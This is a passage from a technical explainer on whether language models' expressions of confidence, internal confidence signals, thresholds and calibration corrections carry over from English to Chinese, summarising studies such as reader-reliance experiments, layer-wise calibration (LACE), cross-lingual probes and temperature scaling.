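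Translation errors could account for some of the 18%, but they are less likely to explain the 80%, which doesn't depend on whether the answers are right. The phrases in the prompts, which came from different people in each language, are a more plausible cause. If the Mandarin phrases were stronger, GPT-4o may have copied them. The Mandarin answers also date from February 2025, five months after the others, though the paper lists the same version of GPT-4o for all five languages.

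The Mandarin raters agreed with each other less than the English ones did. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, was 0.26 in Mandarin and 0.45 in English, where 1 means complete agreement. A low kappa can arise even when raters usually agree, because they agree often by chance if one label is very common. Suppose they call 80% of phrases strong and the rest moderate. They would then agree by chance 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and a kappa of 0.26 would correspond to actual agreement of

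0.68 + 0.26 × (1 − 0.68) = 0.76

If the English labels were 42% strong, 54% moderate and 4% weak, a kappa of 0.45 would mean agreement of only 0.71. The true figures may differ, because raters labelled each distinct phrase once, no matter how often GPT-4o used it.

Across the languages, raters disagreed most about whether a phrase was moderate or strong, and the 80% figure depends on that boundary. GPT-4o's common Mandarin phrases include 我有把握它是 X ("I have assurance that it is X"), which the raters labelled strong. If two of the three raters had scored such a phrase 5 instead of 6, every answer containing it would have counted as moderate. The exact share of strongly worded answers is therefore uncertain, although the difference from English is large.

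Strong wording may not mislead Chinese readers if they expect it. Rathi and colleagues argue that the models follow the norms of each language, using more boosters in Mandarin and German and more hedges in Japanese. The studies of scientific writing only partly support this for Mandarin, and journal articles are a poor guide to how people answer questions in conversation. Even if GPT-4o follows Chinese norms, its boosters can mislead readers who do not discount them enough to allow for its errors. Researchers have to test readers to find out whether they discount boosters enough.

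### How bilingual readers responded

Rathi and colleagues tested this with speakers of English and one other language, recruiting 45 people each for French, German and Japanese. Participants had to report at least advanced proficiency. Each answered 30 questions in one language and then 30 in the other, with the order of the languages chosen at random. Testing the same people in both languages keeps differences between individuals, such as how much they trust AI, from looking like differences between languages.

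The questions came from a set of 60 on geography, such as the capital of Kiribati, and were very hard so that participants would rarely know the answer. Participants saw the question and only the opening words of the model's reply, such as "It is most likely", then chose between using the reply and looking up the answer themselves later. In each language, five openings were strong, 15 were moderate, five were weak, and five were plain, such as "The answer is".

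Participants never saw the answer itself, so their choice couldn't depend on whether it was right. Rathi and colleagues could therefore multiply how often people relied on strong wording by how often GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong. The product, which they call overreliance risk, estimates how often a reader who sees a strongly worded answer will rely on it and be wrong.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
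|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on strong wording | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| Strongly worded answers that were wrong (GPT-4o) | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Overreliance risk | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |

GPT-4o hedged far more in Japanese, where 59% of its certainty phrases were weak. But participants relied more on weak, moderate and strong wording alike in Japanese than in English, so the extra hedging may not better protect Japanese readers from its mistakes. A likely reason for the greater reliance is that hedges are so common in Japanese that readers no longer take them as a warning.

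The overreliance risk does not account for how often the model uses strong wording. At most 41% of the Japanese phrases can be strong, since 59% are weak. Out of every 100 Japanese answers with a certainty phrase, at most 4.8 would be strongly worded, wrong and relied on (0.41 × 11.7), compared with 3.1 in English (0.42 × 7.5). The Japanese figure would be lower than the English one if fewer than about 27% of the Japanese phrases were strong. But these figures count only strong phrases, and readers' greater trust in Japanese hedges would add to the number of wrong answers they rely on.

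### What this implies for Chinese readers

Rathi and colleagues left Mandarin out of the reader experiment because the models produced too few weak phrases to fill all three categories. They therefore didn't measure how much Chinese readers rely on strong wording, and the Japanese result can't be used as a substitute. Strong wording is rare in Japanese, which may make it more convincing. GPT-4o used it most of the time in Mandarin, so readers might learn to discount it.

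Chinese readers would have to discount strong wording heavily to end up no worse off than English readers. In English, 4.7 in 100 answers with a certainty phrase were strongly worded and wrong, and readers relied on strong wording 66% of the time, which gives the 3.1 in 100 above. In Mandarin, 14.4 in 100 were strongly worded and wrong. To rely on no more than 3.1 in 100 such answers, Chinese readers would have to rely on strong wording only about 22% of the time (3.1 / 14.4).

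Reliance was well above that in every language tested, with the lowest rate, 54.5%, in French. German may be the closest comparison to Chinese, because GPT-4o also used more strong wording in German than in English, at 53% of its certainty phrases. German-English bilinguals relied less on strong wording in German, but still relied on it 62% of the time. If Chinese readers behaved the same way, they would rely on about 9 wrong answers in every 100 that carried a certainty phrase. This estimate is rough because it combines exam questions with choices about geography and depends on the uncertain 80%.

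Answers with no certainty phrase may matter more in everyday use than strongly worded ones. Rathi and colleagues note that people tend to rely on these plain answers even more, and more than three-quarters of GPT-4o's Mandarin answers were plain even though the prompt asked for a certainty phrase. Teaching a model to use fewer boosters in Mandarin would do little good if the model replaced them with plain statements instead of hedges.

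No later study seems to measure Chinese readers' reliance on certainty words. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) tested whether models use such words consistently, but only in English, and warned that the words may have different meanings in other languages. An experiment is possible despite the shortage of weak Mandarin phrases, because GPT-4o produced some, including 我猜它是 X, and researchers could write others by hand, as Rathi and colleagues did for the plain openings. Participants should include people who read mainly Chinese, because bilinguals may apply habits from English when they read Chinese.

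## Whether one internal confidence signal serves both languages

Option probabilities, stated percentages and certainty words all come from a model's output. A model's internal calculations could contain a reliable sign of whether its answer is right even if the model fails to express it in Chinese, so some researchers look for the sign there. If the sign is the same in both languages, a developer could learn to detect it using English answers and then apply the same method to Chinese ones.

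A language model computes its output in a stack of layers. LLaMA3 has 32 layers in its 8-billion-parameter version and 80 in its 70-billion-parameter one. After each layer, every token has a hidden state, a list of numbers (4,096 in the smaller version) that represents what the model has computed so far about that token and the text before it. Each layer adds an update to the list it receives:

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + (update from layer l)

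After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by a large matrix, W, to get a logit for every token in its vocabulary.

The layers nearest the input and output are the most specific to one language, while in the middle layers, a question and its translation tend to have more similar hidden states. Researchers disagree about why. According to Kyriakou and colleagues, some studies find that models convert other languages into a form shaped by English, while others find a form that belongs to no language. *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (Xiao, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes Alibaba's Qwen models as possibly working in both English and Chinese in the middle layers. If so, a confidence signal might transfer between the two languages more easily in Qwen than in a model trained mainly on English.

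### Reading confidence from each layer

*Beyond the Final Layer*, the source of the six-model comparison of option probabilities, takes its title from a test of where in the model confidence is best calibrated. Normally only the last hidden state goes through the matrix W. Zhou and colleagues applied W to the hidden state after every layer, as if the model had stopped there:

pₗ = softmax(W hₗ)

They then looked up the probability of the model's final answer at each layer. Suppose the final answer is B, and the last layer gives it a probability of 0.40 while layer 29 gives it 0.55. Both layers are scored on the same answer, so only the confidence differs. If about 55% of such answers are right, layer 29 is better calibrated. Repeating this for all the questions gives an ECE for every layer.

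In English, LLaMA3's ECE fell steadily with depth and was lowest at the last layer. In most other languages it was lowest earlier, from about layer 24 of 32, and then rose. Taking confidence from layer 29 instead of the last layer lowered ECE by more than 0.13 in German and more than 0.16 in Hindi, but slightly raised it in English. The same general pattern appeared in all eight model families and in the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA. The paper doesn't name a best layer for Chinese, and LLaMA3's Chinese results on this test are doubtful.

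Zhou and colleagues suggest that the last layers adapt to producing English, because most fine-tuning is in English, and that this adaptation distorts confidence in other languages. The results fit this explanation but don't test it. A direct test would compare a model's layers before and after fine-tuning.

Another possible explanation is the suspected problem with extracting answers. If the model's top-ranked token isn't an answer letter, an earlier layer that gives that token a low probability will look well calibrated, even if that only reflects a formatting failure. This could matter a lot in Chinese, where LLaMA3 and Mistral scored below chance.

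The team also tested LLaMA3 on maths problems that it solved in writing, in eight languages that did not include Chinese. They measured confidence by the margin between the two most likely tokens at each step. The ECE of this signal fell from 0.369 at the last layer to 0.062 at layer 28 in Japanese, and from 0.660 to 0.016 at layer 23 in Bengali. But LLaMA3 solved only 18% of the Bengali problems, so a constant confidence of 18% would give a similarly low ECE. The paper also gives no AUROC for these layers.

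### Choosing layers for each language

The team turned the layer analysis into a method called LACE (Language-Aware Confidence Ensemble). For each language, it uses labelled questions to find the layers with a lower ECE than the final layer. It averages the probabilities from those layers, then fits a correction for that language, such as temperature scaling or isotonic regression. Isotonic regression maps each confidence to a new value along a fitted curve that never slopes downwards.

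The table gives average results over the 15 languages of MMMLU, on questions that the team hadn't used to choose the layers.

| Method | ECE, LLaMA3 | AUROC, LLaMA3 | ECE, Aya | AUROC, Aya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.224 | 0.641 | 0.244 | 0.683 |
| Last layer, one isotonic correction for all languages | 0.202 | 0.635 | 0.092 | 0.681 |
| Best single layer for all languages | 0.143 | 0.714 | 0.176 | 0.667 |
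| LACE without the correction | 0.060 | 0.729 | 0.114 | 0.684 |
| LACE with an isotonic correction per language | 0.031 | 0.691 | 0.035 | 0.671 |

LLaMA3's AUROC rises from 0.641 to 0.729 under LACE, so its earlier layers contain information about correctness missing from the last layer's probability. Aya's AUROC hardly changes. Its confidence was simply too high, and a single correction to the last layer lowers its ECE more than choosing layers does.

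The table has no results for the last layer with a separate correction for each language. LACE gets such a correction, but the last layer gets only a shared one, so part of LACE's advantage may come from treating each language separately rather than from using earlier layers. The doubts about the study's ECE calculation also apply here, and LACE uses ECE to choose its layers. However, the AUROC gain for LLaMA3 doesn't depend on that calculation.

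LACE helped less with free-text answers. When layers were chosen on one part of the data and tested on the rest, LLaMA3's average ECE outside English fell from 0.384 to 0.193 on the maths problems, but only from 0.257 to 0.211 on short factual questions. In English, ECE rose by about 0.03 on both tests. These tests had only 100 examples per language, so the choice of layers was probably unstable.

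The main experiment used 1,000 labelled questions per language. To test whether fewer would be enough, the team compared the layers chosen from smaller samples with the original choice, using the Jaccard index (the number of layers in both sets divided by the number in either). The index was 0.88 on average with 500 questions, but only 0.51 with 100. A Chinese version of LACE would therefore need about 500 marked Chinese answers for each model.

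Labels from a related language might reduce that number. In the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA, Chinese, Japanese and Korean had clearly overlapping sets of good layers, much as the Western European languages did. The grouping was less clear in the smaller model. For Chinese, a developer could try layers chosen on Japanese data, but the paper doesn't test this.

The "good" layers for English overlapped little with those for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, but this doesn't show that confidence is represented in different layers for English and Chinese. A layer counts as "good" only if it is better calibrated than the final layer. When English is already best calibrated at the final layer, as in the smaller LLaMA3, few or no layers qualify, so the overlap with any other language has to be small.

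In practice, the layer sets may be fairly interchangeable. Deliberately mislabelling the language of one test question in five, so that LACE used another language's layers, raised LLaMA3's ECE only from 0.060 to 0.063.

### A probe trained in one language

LACE needs labels in every language. Kyriakou and colleagues tested whether labels in one language are enough. They had two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, answer short questions in six languages, and used GPT-4.1 models to mark the answers. The questions came from MKQA and from Global-MMLU, another translation of MMLU, from which they kept only the questions that make sense without answer options. They trained a probe on the hidden states to predict whether each answer was right.

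The probe first takes a weighted average of the hidden states from all layers:

αₗ = exp(wₗ) / Σₖ exp(wₖ)

h̄ = Σₗ αₗ hₗ

It then turns this average into a confidence between 0 and 1:

confidence = σ(v · h̄ + b)

Training sets w, v and b. The weights w determine how much each layer counts, and v determines how much each number in the hidden state counts. The constant b raises or lowers the confidence of every answer. The function σ is the same one P(True) uses.

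The main experiment trained the probe on French answers and applied it unchanged to five other languages. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, with the hidden state at the last token of the answer as the probe's input.

| Language | MKQA accuracy | MKQA AUROC | MKQA ECE | Global-MMLU accuracy | Global-MMLU AUROC | Global-MMLU ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French (training) | 18% | 0.82 | 0.12 | 27% | 0.78 | 0.16 |
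| Spanish | 18% | 0.82 | 0.20 | 26% | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| English | 26% | 0.70 | 0.22 | 40% | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Polish | 16% | 0.73 | 0.24 | 23% | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Russian | 13% | 0.80 | 0.16 | 22% | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Japanese | 12% | 0.64 | 0.16 | 22% | 0.72 | 0.31 |

The probe ranked answers better than chance in every language. Its low ECE of 0.16 for Japanese on MKQA is weak evidence of good calibration, because Qwen3-8B got only 12% of those questions right. Assigning 0% confidence to every answer would give a lower ECE of 0.12.

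The table shows only a loose link between ranking and linguistic distance, since Russian did almost as well as French on MKQA. The link is clearer across all pairs of training and test languages, where ranking transferred best between languages of the same family and script. Calibration instead transferred best between languages in which the model had similar accuracy.

The six languages did not include Chinese. The closest available substitute is Japanese, which, like Chinese, differs from English in language family and script. The table compares a probe trained on English with one trained on Japanese, both tested on Japanese.

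| Model and test | AUROC, trained on English | AUROC, trained on Japanese | ECE, trained on English | ECE, trained on Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, MKQA | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3, Global-MMLU | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1, MKQA | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.1, Global-MMLU | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

On Global-MMLU, the English probe ranked Japanese answers almost as well as the Japanese probe did. The gap was larger on MKQA, especially with Llama 3.1, and the English probe was worse calibrated in all four cases.

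### Why ranking and calibration transfer differently

A simplified example shows how a difference in accuracy between the languages can harm a probe's calibration without affecting its ranking of answers. Suppose the probe detects either a strong or a weak sign that an answer is right. In both languages, 75% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones show the strong sign, but the model gets 40 of 100 questions right in English and 20 of 100 in Chinese.

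| | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers with the strong sign | 30 of 40 | 15 of 20 |
| Wrong answers with the strong sign | 15 of 60 | 20 of 80 |
| Share right, strong sign | 30/45 = 67% | 15/35 = 43% |
| Share right, weak sign | 10/55 = 18% | 5/65 = 8% |

A probe calibrated on the English answers assigns 67% to the strong sign and 18% to the weak one. It assigns the same confidences in Chinese, where they are too high. Its Chinese ECE is

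0.35 × |0.43 − 0.67| + 0.65 × |0.08 − 0.18| = 0.15

AUROC is 0.75 in both languages, because it depends only on how often right and wrong answers show each sign.

A single adjustment corrects both Chinese confidences. The odds of a right answer are 40 to 60 in English and 20 to 80 in Chinese, so the Chinese odds are 0.375 times the English ones. A confidence of 67% means odds of 2 to 1. Multiplying by 0.375 gives 0.75 to 1, or 43%. The same step turns 18% into 8%. In the probe's formula, this amounts to lowering only b, by about 1. Temperature scaling can't make this adjustment, because it leaves a confidence of 50% unchanged.

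Differences in accuracy can't explain all of the results, though. Llama 3.1 answered 27% of the MKQA questions correctly in French and 24% in Spanish, a difference far too small to account for the rise in the French-trained probe's ECE from 0.11 in French to 0.54 in Spanish. The probe's AUROC fell only from 0.82 to 0.77.

A constant offset between the hidden states of the two languages could also produce this error. If every Spanish hidden state differs from its French counterpart by the same list of numbers, δ, the probe's score for every answer changes by v · δ. If this adds 2 to each score, an answer that should get 20% confidence gets 65%. All the other confidences rise too, but their order stays the same. Changing b would correct this, so the probe may need only one number fitted on Chinese answers, whatever the cause.

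The training method also encourages overconfidence regardless of language, even in French. Because most answers were wrong, Kyriakou and colleagues gave the right ones extra weight, in proportion to the imbalance. At 18% accuracy, each right answer counts as much as 4.6 wrong ones. An answer with an 18% chance of being right then has weighted odds of 0.18 × 4.6 to 0.82, or about 1 to 1, so training pushes its confidence towards 50%. Anyone who wants to use the confidences as probabilities should first remove the extra weight or correct its effect.

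### Probes tested on Chinese and English

Xiao and colleagues, who work mainly at Alibaba, trained probes on both Chinese and English, but for a different task. Their probes predicted whether a question rests on a false premise, as "When did Google release ChatGPT?" does. The main test had 1,200 questions in each of eight languages. GPT-4o translated them from English, and linguists checked the translations.

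The team trained a probe on each layer of several Qwen and Llama models, then tested it in the other languages. Transfer was weakest in the early layers and strongest in the middle layers or just above them. In Qwen2.5-7B, transfer was best at layer 19, where a probe trained on English had an accuracy of 89% in English and 79% in Khmer. Khmer was the hardest language to transfer to, so the loss from English to Chinese was presumably smaller.

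Much of the loss came from the constant offset, described above, between the two languages' hidden states. Mean-shifting removes this offset by averaging the hidden states in each language and adding the difference between the averages to every hidden state in the new language. It doesn't require any marked answers. A more flexible method, which fits a linear map between the two languages, closed most of the remaining gap.

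Mean-shifting may work less well for predicting whether answers are right. A false premise is false in every language, so the Chinese and English sets have the same share of false-premise questions, but their shares of right answers differ. If a model knows less in Chinese, part of the difference between the average hidden states may reflect that, and mean-shifting would remove that part. The probe would then be roughly as confident in Chinese as in English, even though more of the Chinese answers were wrong.

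Two studies without Chinese data give mixed results on whether probes transfer between languages. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) tested English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Their probes worked well when trained and tested in the same language, even where the model was much less accurate than in English. Probes trained only on English did poorly in the other languages, possibly because they read only the last layer. Kyriakou and colleagues found that removing some of the later layers from their probe could improve its transfer, while removing the middle layers made it worse.

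*CrossHallu* (2026) tested six models in English and Arabic and found transfer feasible for some, including Phi4-mini and Ministral. Those models separated right from wrong answers to some extent in each language and had similar hidden states in both. A good result for one model on Chinese and English would therefore be weak evidence that another model would do as well.

### A shared signal that still needs correcting

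Zhou and colleagues' layer analysis found the best-calibrated layers near the end of the model, while the French-trained probe relied most on the middle layers. This difference in where the signal appears may come from how each method decodes the hidden states. The matrix W is made for the last layer, so it works only on hidden states that are already close to the final output. A probe learns its own mapping from the hidden states, so it can use earlier layers.

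Neither study shows that one uncorrected signal is well calibrated in every language. LACE chooses layers and fits a correction for each language separately. The French-trained probe often ranks answers well in other languages, but its confidence scores can be far too high. Even if a model has one internal signal for both English and Chinese, a developer would still have to adjust it on Chinese answers before treating it as a probability.

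A direct test for Chinese would be fairly easy to run, since MKQA and Global-MMLU both have Chinese versions. Researchers would train one probe on English answers and another on Chinese answers, then test each in both languages. They should put all versions of a question in the same set, either training or test, so that no probe is tested in Chinese on a question it was trained on in English. They should report AUROC, as well as ECE before and after adjusting b on a small set of Chinese answers. If that adjustment removed most of the error, the two languages would share a signal that differs only by a constant.

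People would also have to check the marking of the Chinese answers. In Kyriakou and colleagues' sample of about 50 Japanese answers, the GPT-4.1 judge accepted only 62% of the ones reviewers considered right. The test should cover at least one model trained heavily on Chinese, such as Qwen, and one trained mainly on English, because the signal may transfer in one and not the other.

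## English thresholds, corrections and training applied to Chinese

Most developers test and adjust their systems in English first. They might then reuse the English confidence threshold, any correction to the model's probabilities, and the training data for Chinese. If these also work there, developers save the cost of collecting and marking Chinese answers.

Two figures describe how well a confidence threshold τ works:

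coverage = accepted answers / all answers

accuracy of accepted answers = accepted answers that are right / accepted answers

To set the threshold, a developer grades a sample of answers and picks the lowest τ at which the accepted answers reach a target accuracy, such as 95%. This τ can differ from 0.95, because an underconfident model's answers with a confidence of 0.8 or more may be 95% correct. A threshold set in English therefore works in Chinese if the accepted answers are correct equally often in both languages, even if the model is badly calibrated in both.

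### An English threshold in Chinese

Du and colleagues tested this on the 25 decision models from their translation experiment. Developers fine-tune decision models to return a probability for each option of a fixed question, such as which tool a request needs or whether a message is harmful. The 25 models have 26 to 57 billion parameters and rank near the top of a public leaderboard that tests only in English. For each model, the team found the lowest threshold that gave 95% accuracy on English items, then applied it to the same items in 13 other languages.

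The table gives averages over the 25 models for Chinese and for Tamil, the language with the largest loss of accuracy.

| | Chinese | Tamil |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy from English | −2.2 points | −7.8 points |
| Change in average confidence from English | −1.0 point | −5.0 points |
| Accuracy of accepted answers, English threshold | 93.1% | 90.0% |
| Wrong answers per 100 accepted (5.0 in English) | 6.9 | 10.0 |
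| AUROC, English → this language | 0.878 → 0.851 | 0.895 → 0.853 |

Using the English threshold raises wrong answers among those accepted from 5.0 to 6.9 per 100 in Chinese and doubles them in Tamil. The 95% interval for the Chinese accuracy is 92.3% to 93.8%, so chance is unlikely to explain the increase. The loss may be larger in practice, because about a fifth of the non-English items were translated by LLMs, and these items understate the gap.

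Overconfidence was higher in Chinese than in English in 24 of the 25 models. Models built on Alibaba's Qwen3.8 did no better than those built on Google's Gemma 4. From English to Chinese, overconfidence grew by an average of 1.3 points in both groups, and accuracy fell by an average of 2.2 and 2.3 points, respectively. In Tamil, however, the Qwen3.8 models lost 15.4 points of accuracy and the Gemma 4 models lost 4.0, so the base model can matter a great deal in other languages.

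Averaged over the 13 languages, accuracy and confidence both fell by 1.4 points on reasoning questions, but on knowledge questions accuracy fell by 6.5 points and confidence by only 3.3. An English threshold is therefore more likely to work for maths problems than for exam questions about facts.

### A fixed threshold in commercial services

A borrowed threshold can also fail by rejecting too many correct answers. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial decision services with a fixed threshold of 0.9 on 1,000 voice-assistant requests from MASSIVE, a dataset of English requests and their translations into 50 other languages. For each request, the service picked the user's intent, such as setting an alarm, from 59 options.

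Each cell gives accuracy over all requests, then coverage.

| Service | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna (OpenAI) | 78%, 59% | 77%, 54% | 74%, 48% |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 88%, 75% | 84%, 71% | 81%, 67% |
| Perplexity Decider | 88%, 78% | 84%, 74% | 82%, 70% |

Lower accuracy explains only part of the lower coverage. When a service got both versions of a request right, it still accepted the English one more often, by 3 to 6 percentage points over simplified Chinese and 5 to 10 over traditional Chinese. At most 8.2% of accepted answers were wrong in any language, so the main problem with the fixed threshold on this task is that it sends correct Chinese answers to a person for review.

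The same threshold let through far more errors on XNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. On 300 sentence pairs, 11% of gpt-6-luna's accepted answers were wrong in English and 24% in Chinese. Defects in the Chinese translation or its labels may explain some of these errors. Still, a threshold that is too strict for one task can be too lenient for another, even with the same model and languages.

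The language of the prompt also affects coverage. In the tests above, only the user's message was in Chinese; the question and the descriptions of the options were in English. Yao and colleagues then translated the question and descriptions for 150 MASSIVE requests. In simplified Chinese, gpt-6-luna's coverage fell from 53% to 27%, although its accuracy was almost unchanged (78% and 79%) and none of the accepted answers was wrong in either case. The other two services changed little on average. A developer who translates the prompt may therefore need a new threshold even if users' messages stay the same.

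### Setting a new threshold with Chinese answers

Developers can grade some Chinese answers and use them to fit a new threshold instead of reusing the English one. Du and colleagues measured how many graded answers this requires, testing each threshold on items not used to set it.

| Threshold applied to Chinese | Accuracy of accepted answers | Wrong answers per 100 accepted |
|---|---|---|
| From English | 92.9% | 7.1 |
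| From 50 Chinese items | 93.6% | 6.4 |
| From 200 Chinese items | 94.6% | 5.4 |
| From 500 Chinese items | 94.9% | 5.1 |

English thresholds gave 94.9% on new English items, so 500 marked Chinese items closed the gap and 200 closed most of it.

The new threshold reduces coverage. At 95% accuracy, the models accepted 83.7% of their answers in English but only 72.0% in Chinese. Out of every 1,000 answers, 280 would need further checks in Chinese, compared with 163 in English.

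A stricter threshold removes a few wrong answers but rejects many right ones. In Tamil, the English threshold accepted about 80 of every 100 answers, 8 of them wrong. A threshold that restored 95% accuracy accepted 60, 3 of them wrong, so it rejected 15 more right answers to remove 5 wrong ones. In both languages, confidence separates right answers from wrong ones less well than in English (AUROC is lower), and changing the threshold cannot fix this.

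These figures are averages, but a developer sets only one threshold. Yao and colleagues repeatedly set thresholds that kept errors within 5% on a sample, then checked them on new requests. Even with 500 marked items per language, about half the thresholds allowed more than 5% errors on the new requests. Small samples can also give very different thresholds for similar text. With 83 marked items for each script, gpt-6-luna's threshold for simplified Chinese accepted 72% of new requests, and its threshold for traditional Chinese accepted 31%.

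A safer procedure, called Learn-then-Test, accepts a threshold only if the sample would be unlikely at a true error rate above 5%. Suppose a threshold accepts n answers in the sample and all are right. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of this would be 0.95ⁿ. For 90% confidence, it must be at most 0.10:

0.95⁴⁵ = 0.099

The sample must therefore contain at least 45 accepted answers if none is wrong, and more if some are. With 300 marked items per language, the procedure found an acceptable threshold in 63% of attempts for Microsoft's service and 55% for Perplexity's, but only 11% for gpt-6-luna. With 500 items, the rates rose to 87%, 78% and 18%. These rates cover all 51 language versions together, so the rate for Chinese may differ.

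### Rescaling the probabilities

Temperature scaling divides every logit z by one number T before the softmax:

P(option i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

In the earlier example with logits of 2, 4, 1 and 1, option B has a probability of 0.81. With T = 2 it drops to 0.55, and with T = 0.5 it rises to 0.98. B remains the most probable option each time, so accuracy doesn't change.

To choose T, researchers minimise the log loss on a sample of marked answers:

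log loss = −(1/N) × Σᵢ ln P(correct option for question i)

Log loss heavily penalises confident mistakes. If the model gives the correct option a probability of 0.01, that question adds 4.6 to the sum, compared with 0.7 for a probability of 0.5.

Du and colleagues compared a temperature fitted on 500 English items with temperatures fitted on items in each language. The table gives the average ECE over the 13 languages other than English.

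| Base model (number of models) | No correction | English temperature | Own language, 50 items | Own language, 100 items | Own language, 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (13) | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.037 | 0.030 | 0.024 |
| Qwen3.8 (8) | 0.046 | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.031 | 0.024 |
| Qwen3.5 (2) | 0.048 | 0.136 | 0.097 | 0.093 | 0.089 |
| Gemma and Qwen combined (2) | 0.023 | 0.026 | 0.034 | 0.028 | 0.021 |
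| All 25 | 0.041 | 0.038 | 0.041 | 0.035 | 0.029 |

For the 21 models based on Gemma 4 or Qwen3.8, the temperature fitted on English worked about as well as one fitted on 100 items in the target language. A developer with fewer than 100 marked items in that language might therefore do better with the English temperature.

The two Qwen3.5 models are an exception. Even a temperature fitted on 500 items in the right language nearly doubled their ECE, from 0.048 with the probabilities left alone (T = 1). Minimising log loss therefore doesn't always lower ECE, and a developer should check both before using a fitted temperature.

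Du and colleagues report separate temperature results for Swahili, Thai and Tamil but not for Chinese. The English temperature lowered average ECE in all three languages.

### Why the English temperature overcorrects

Before correction, the models were overconfident by 2.7 points on average outside English. The English temperature made them underconfident by 2.1 points on average. The two Qwen3.5 models account for at most 2 × 13.6 / 25 = 1.1 points of that underconfidence, because a model's average underconfidence can't exceed its ECE.

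A likely reason is that the models needed a stronger correction in English. In this test, their uncorrected ECE was 0.052 in English and averaged 0.041 in the other languages. Fitting T by log loss may add to the effect, because a few very confident mistakes can push T higher than the average answer requires.

The temperature fitted on English leaves models underconfident in other languages, while the threshold chosen on English accepts too many wrong answers. Both can happen because a temperature changes the level of confidence, whereas a threshold chosen for 95% accuracy depends on how often the most confident answers are right.

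Suppose a model answers two-option questions, and its highest confidence is 98%. Of the answers at that confidence, 95% are right in English and 93% in Chinese. A temperature of about 1.8 lowers the 98% to 90%, which makes the model underconfident on these answers in both languages. To keep 95% accuracy in English, the developer then has to lower the threshold for accepting answers from 98% to 90%. The system accepts the same answers as before, and 7% of the Chinese ones are still wrong.

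A shared temperature can't make an English threshold safe in Chinese, because it changes confidence in the same way in both languages. Setting a separate threshold for Chinese could help, and so could fitting a correction for each language, as LACE does.

### Earlier evidence on temperature

Temperatures fitted on English data also helped older models. Yang, Dan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs*, trained five models on only English examples to answer questions about a passage, then tested them on 1,190 parallel questions in 12 languages. On average, the share of answers that exactly matched the reference fell from 68% in English to 53% in Chinese, and ECE rose from 0.073 to 0.140. Among the other languages, only Spanish had a lower ECE than Chinese, and the difference was slight.

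For mBERT, a small multilingual model from Google, a temperature fitted on English lowered the average ECE over all 12 languages from 0.164 to 0.063. A temperature fitted on a mix of seven languages lowered the average slightly further, to 0.059, but raised the English ECE from 0.068 to 0.079. Yang and colleagues give the 12-language results as averages, so the improvement in Chinese could be larger or smaller than the average.

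### Training on examples from other languages

A correction fitted after training can't make the model better at telling right answers from wrong ones, so some researchers change the training instead. *On the Calibration of Massively Multilingual Language Models* (Ahuja, Sitaram and colleagues, 2022) tested mBERT and a similar model, XLM, on classification tasks. According to Yang and colleagues, Ahuja's team found poor calibration, especially in languages with little training text, and improved it by adding a few examples from the target language to the English training data.

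Yang and colleagues added 1,000 question-answering examples from five languages to nearly 100 times as much English data. mBERT's average ECE fell from 0.164 to 0.059, about as much as with temperature scaling, and its accuracy rose from 46.8% to 48.4%. They also trained on machine translations of English examples and concluded that a small, cheap set of translations improves calibration. The translations were into Arabic, German, Spanish, Hindi and Vietnamese, so the experiment doesn't show what translated Chinese examples would add.

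Du and colleagues did 81 controlled training runs on three recent base models, mostly with 24,000 examples each, to separate the effect of the base model from that of the fine-tuning. The table shows how much more overconfident the models were outside English than in English, averaged over all 13 languages. Here "13 languages" means half the examples were in English and the rest were spread over the other languages, with 923 in Chinese.

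| Training examples | Gemma 4 | Qwen3.8 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +3.0 points | +2.5 points | +2.5 points |
| English only | +2.1 points | +0.9 points | +1.2 points |
| English and 13 languages | +1.1 points | +1.0 point | +1.8 points |

The team treats differences below 1.0 point as noise. By that standard, training on English examples alone helped both Qwen models, and adding other languages did not help them further. Gemma 4 did best with the multilingual mix. Before training, its average confidence was almost the same in every language, even though its accuracy was 2.8 points lower outside English. Training made its confidence follow accuracy more closely but did not reduce the accuracy gap.

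No run added extra Chinese examples on their own. In Tamil, replacing 2,000 of the 24,000 English examples with Tamil ones cut Qwen3.8's loss of accuracy from 19.6 to 13.9 points. In Vietnamese, Indonesian and Malay, where the loss was 2.6 to 3.4 points, even 8,000 examples recovered little of it. Published models lose about as much accuracy in Chinese as in these three languages, so extra Chinese data might also make little difference.

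### Label smoothing

Label smoothing changes what the model learns from each example. Ordinary training pushes the probability of the correct token towards 1 and of all others towards 0. Label smoothing uses less extreme targets:

target for token k = (1 − β) × yₖ + β / K

Here yₖ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others, K is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and β sets the amount of smoothing. With β = 0.1 and K = 100,000, the target for the correct token is just over 0.9.

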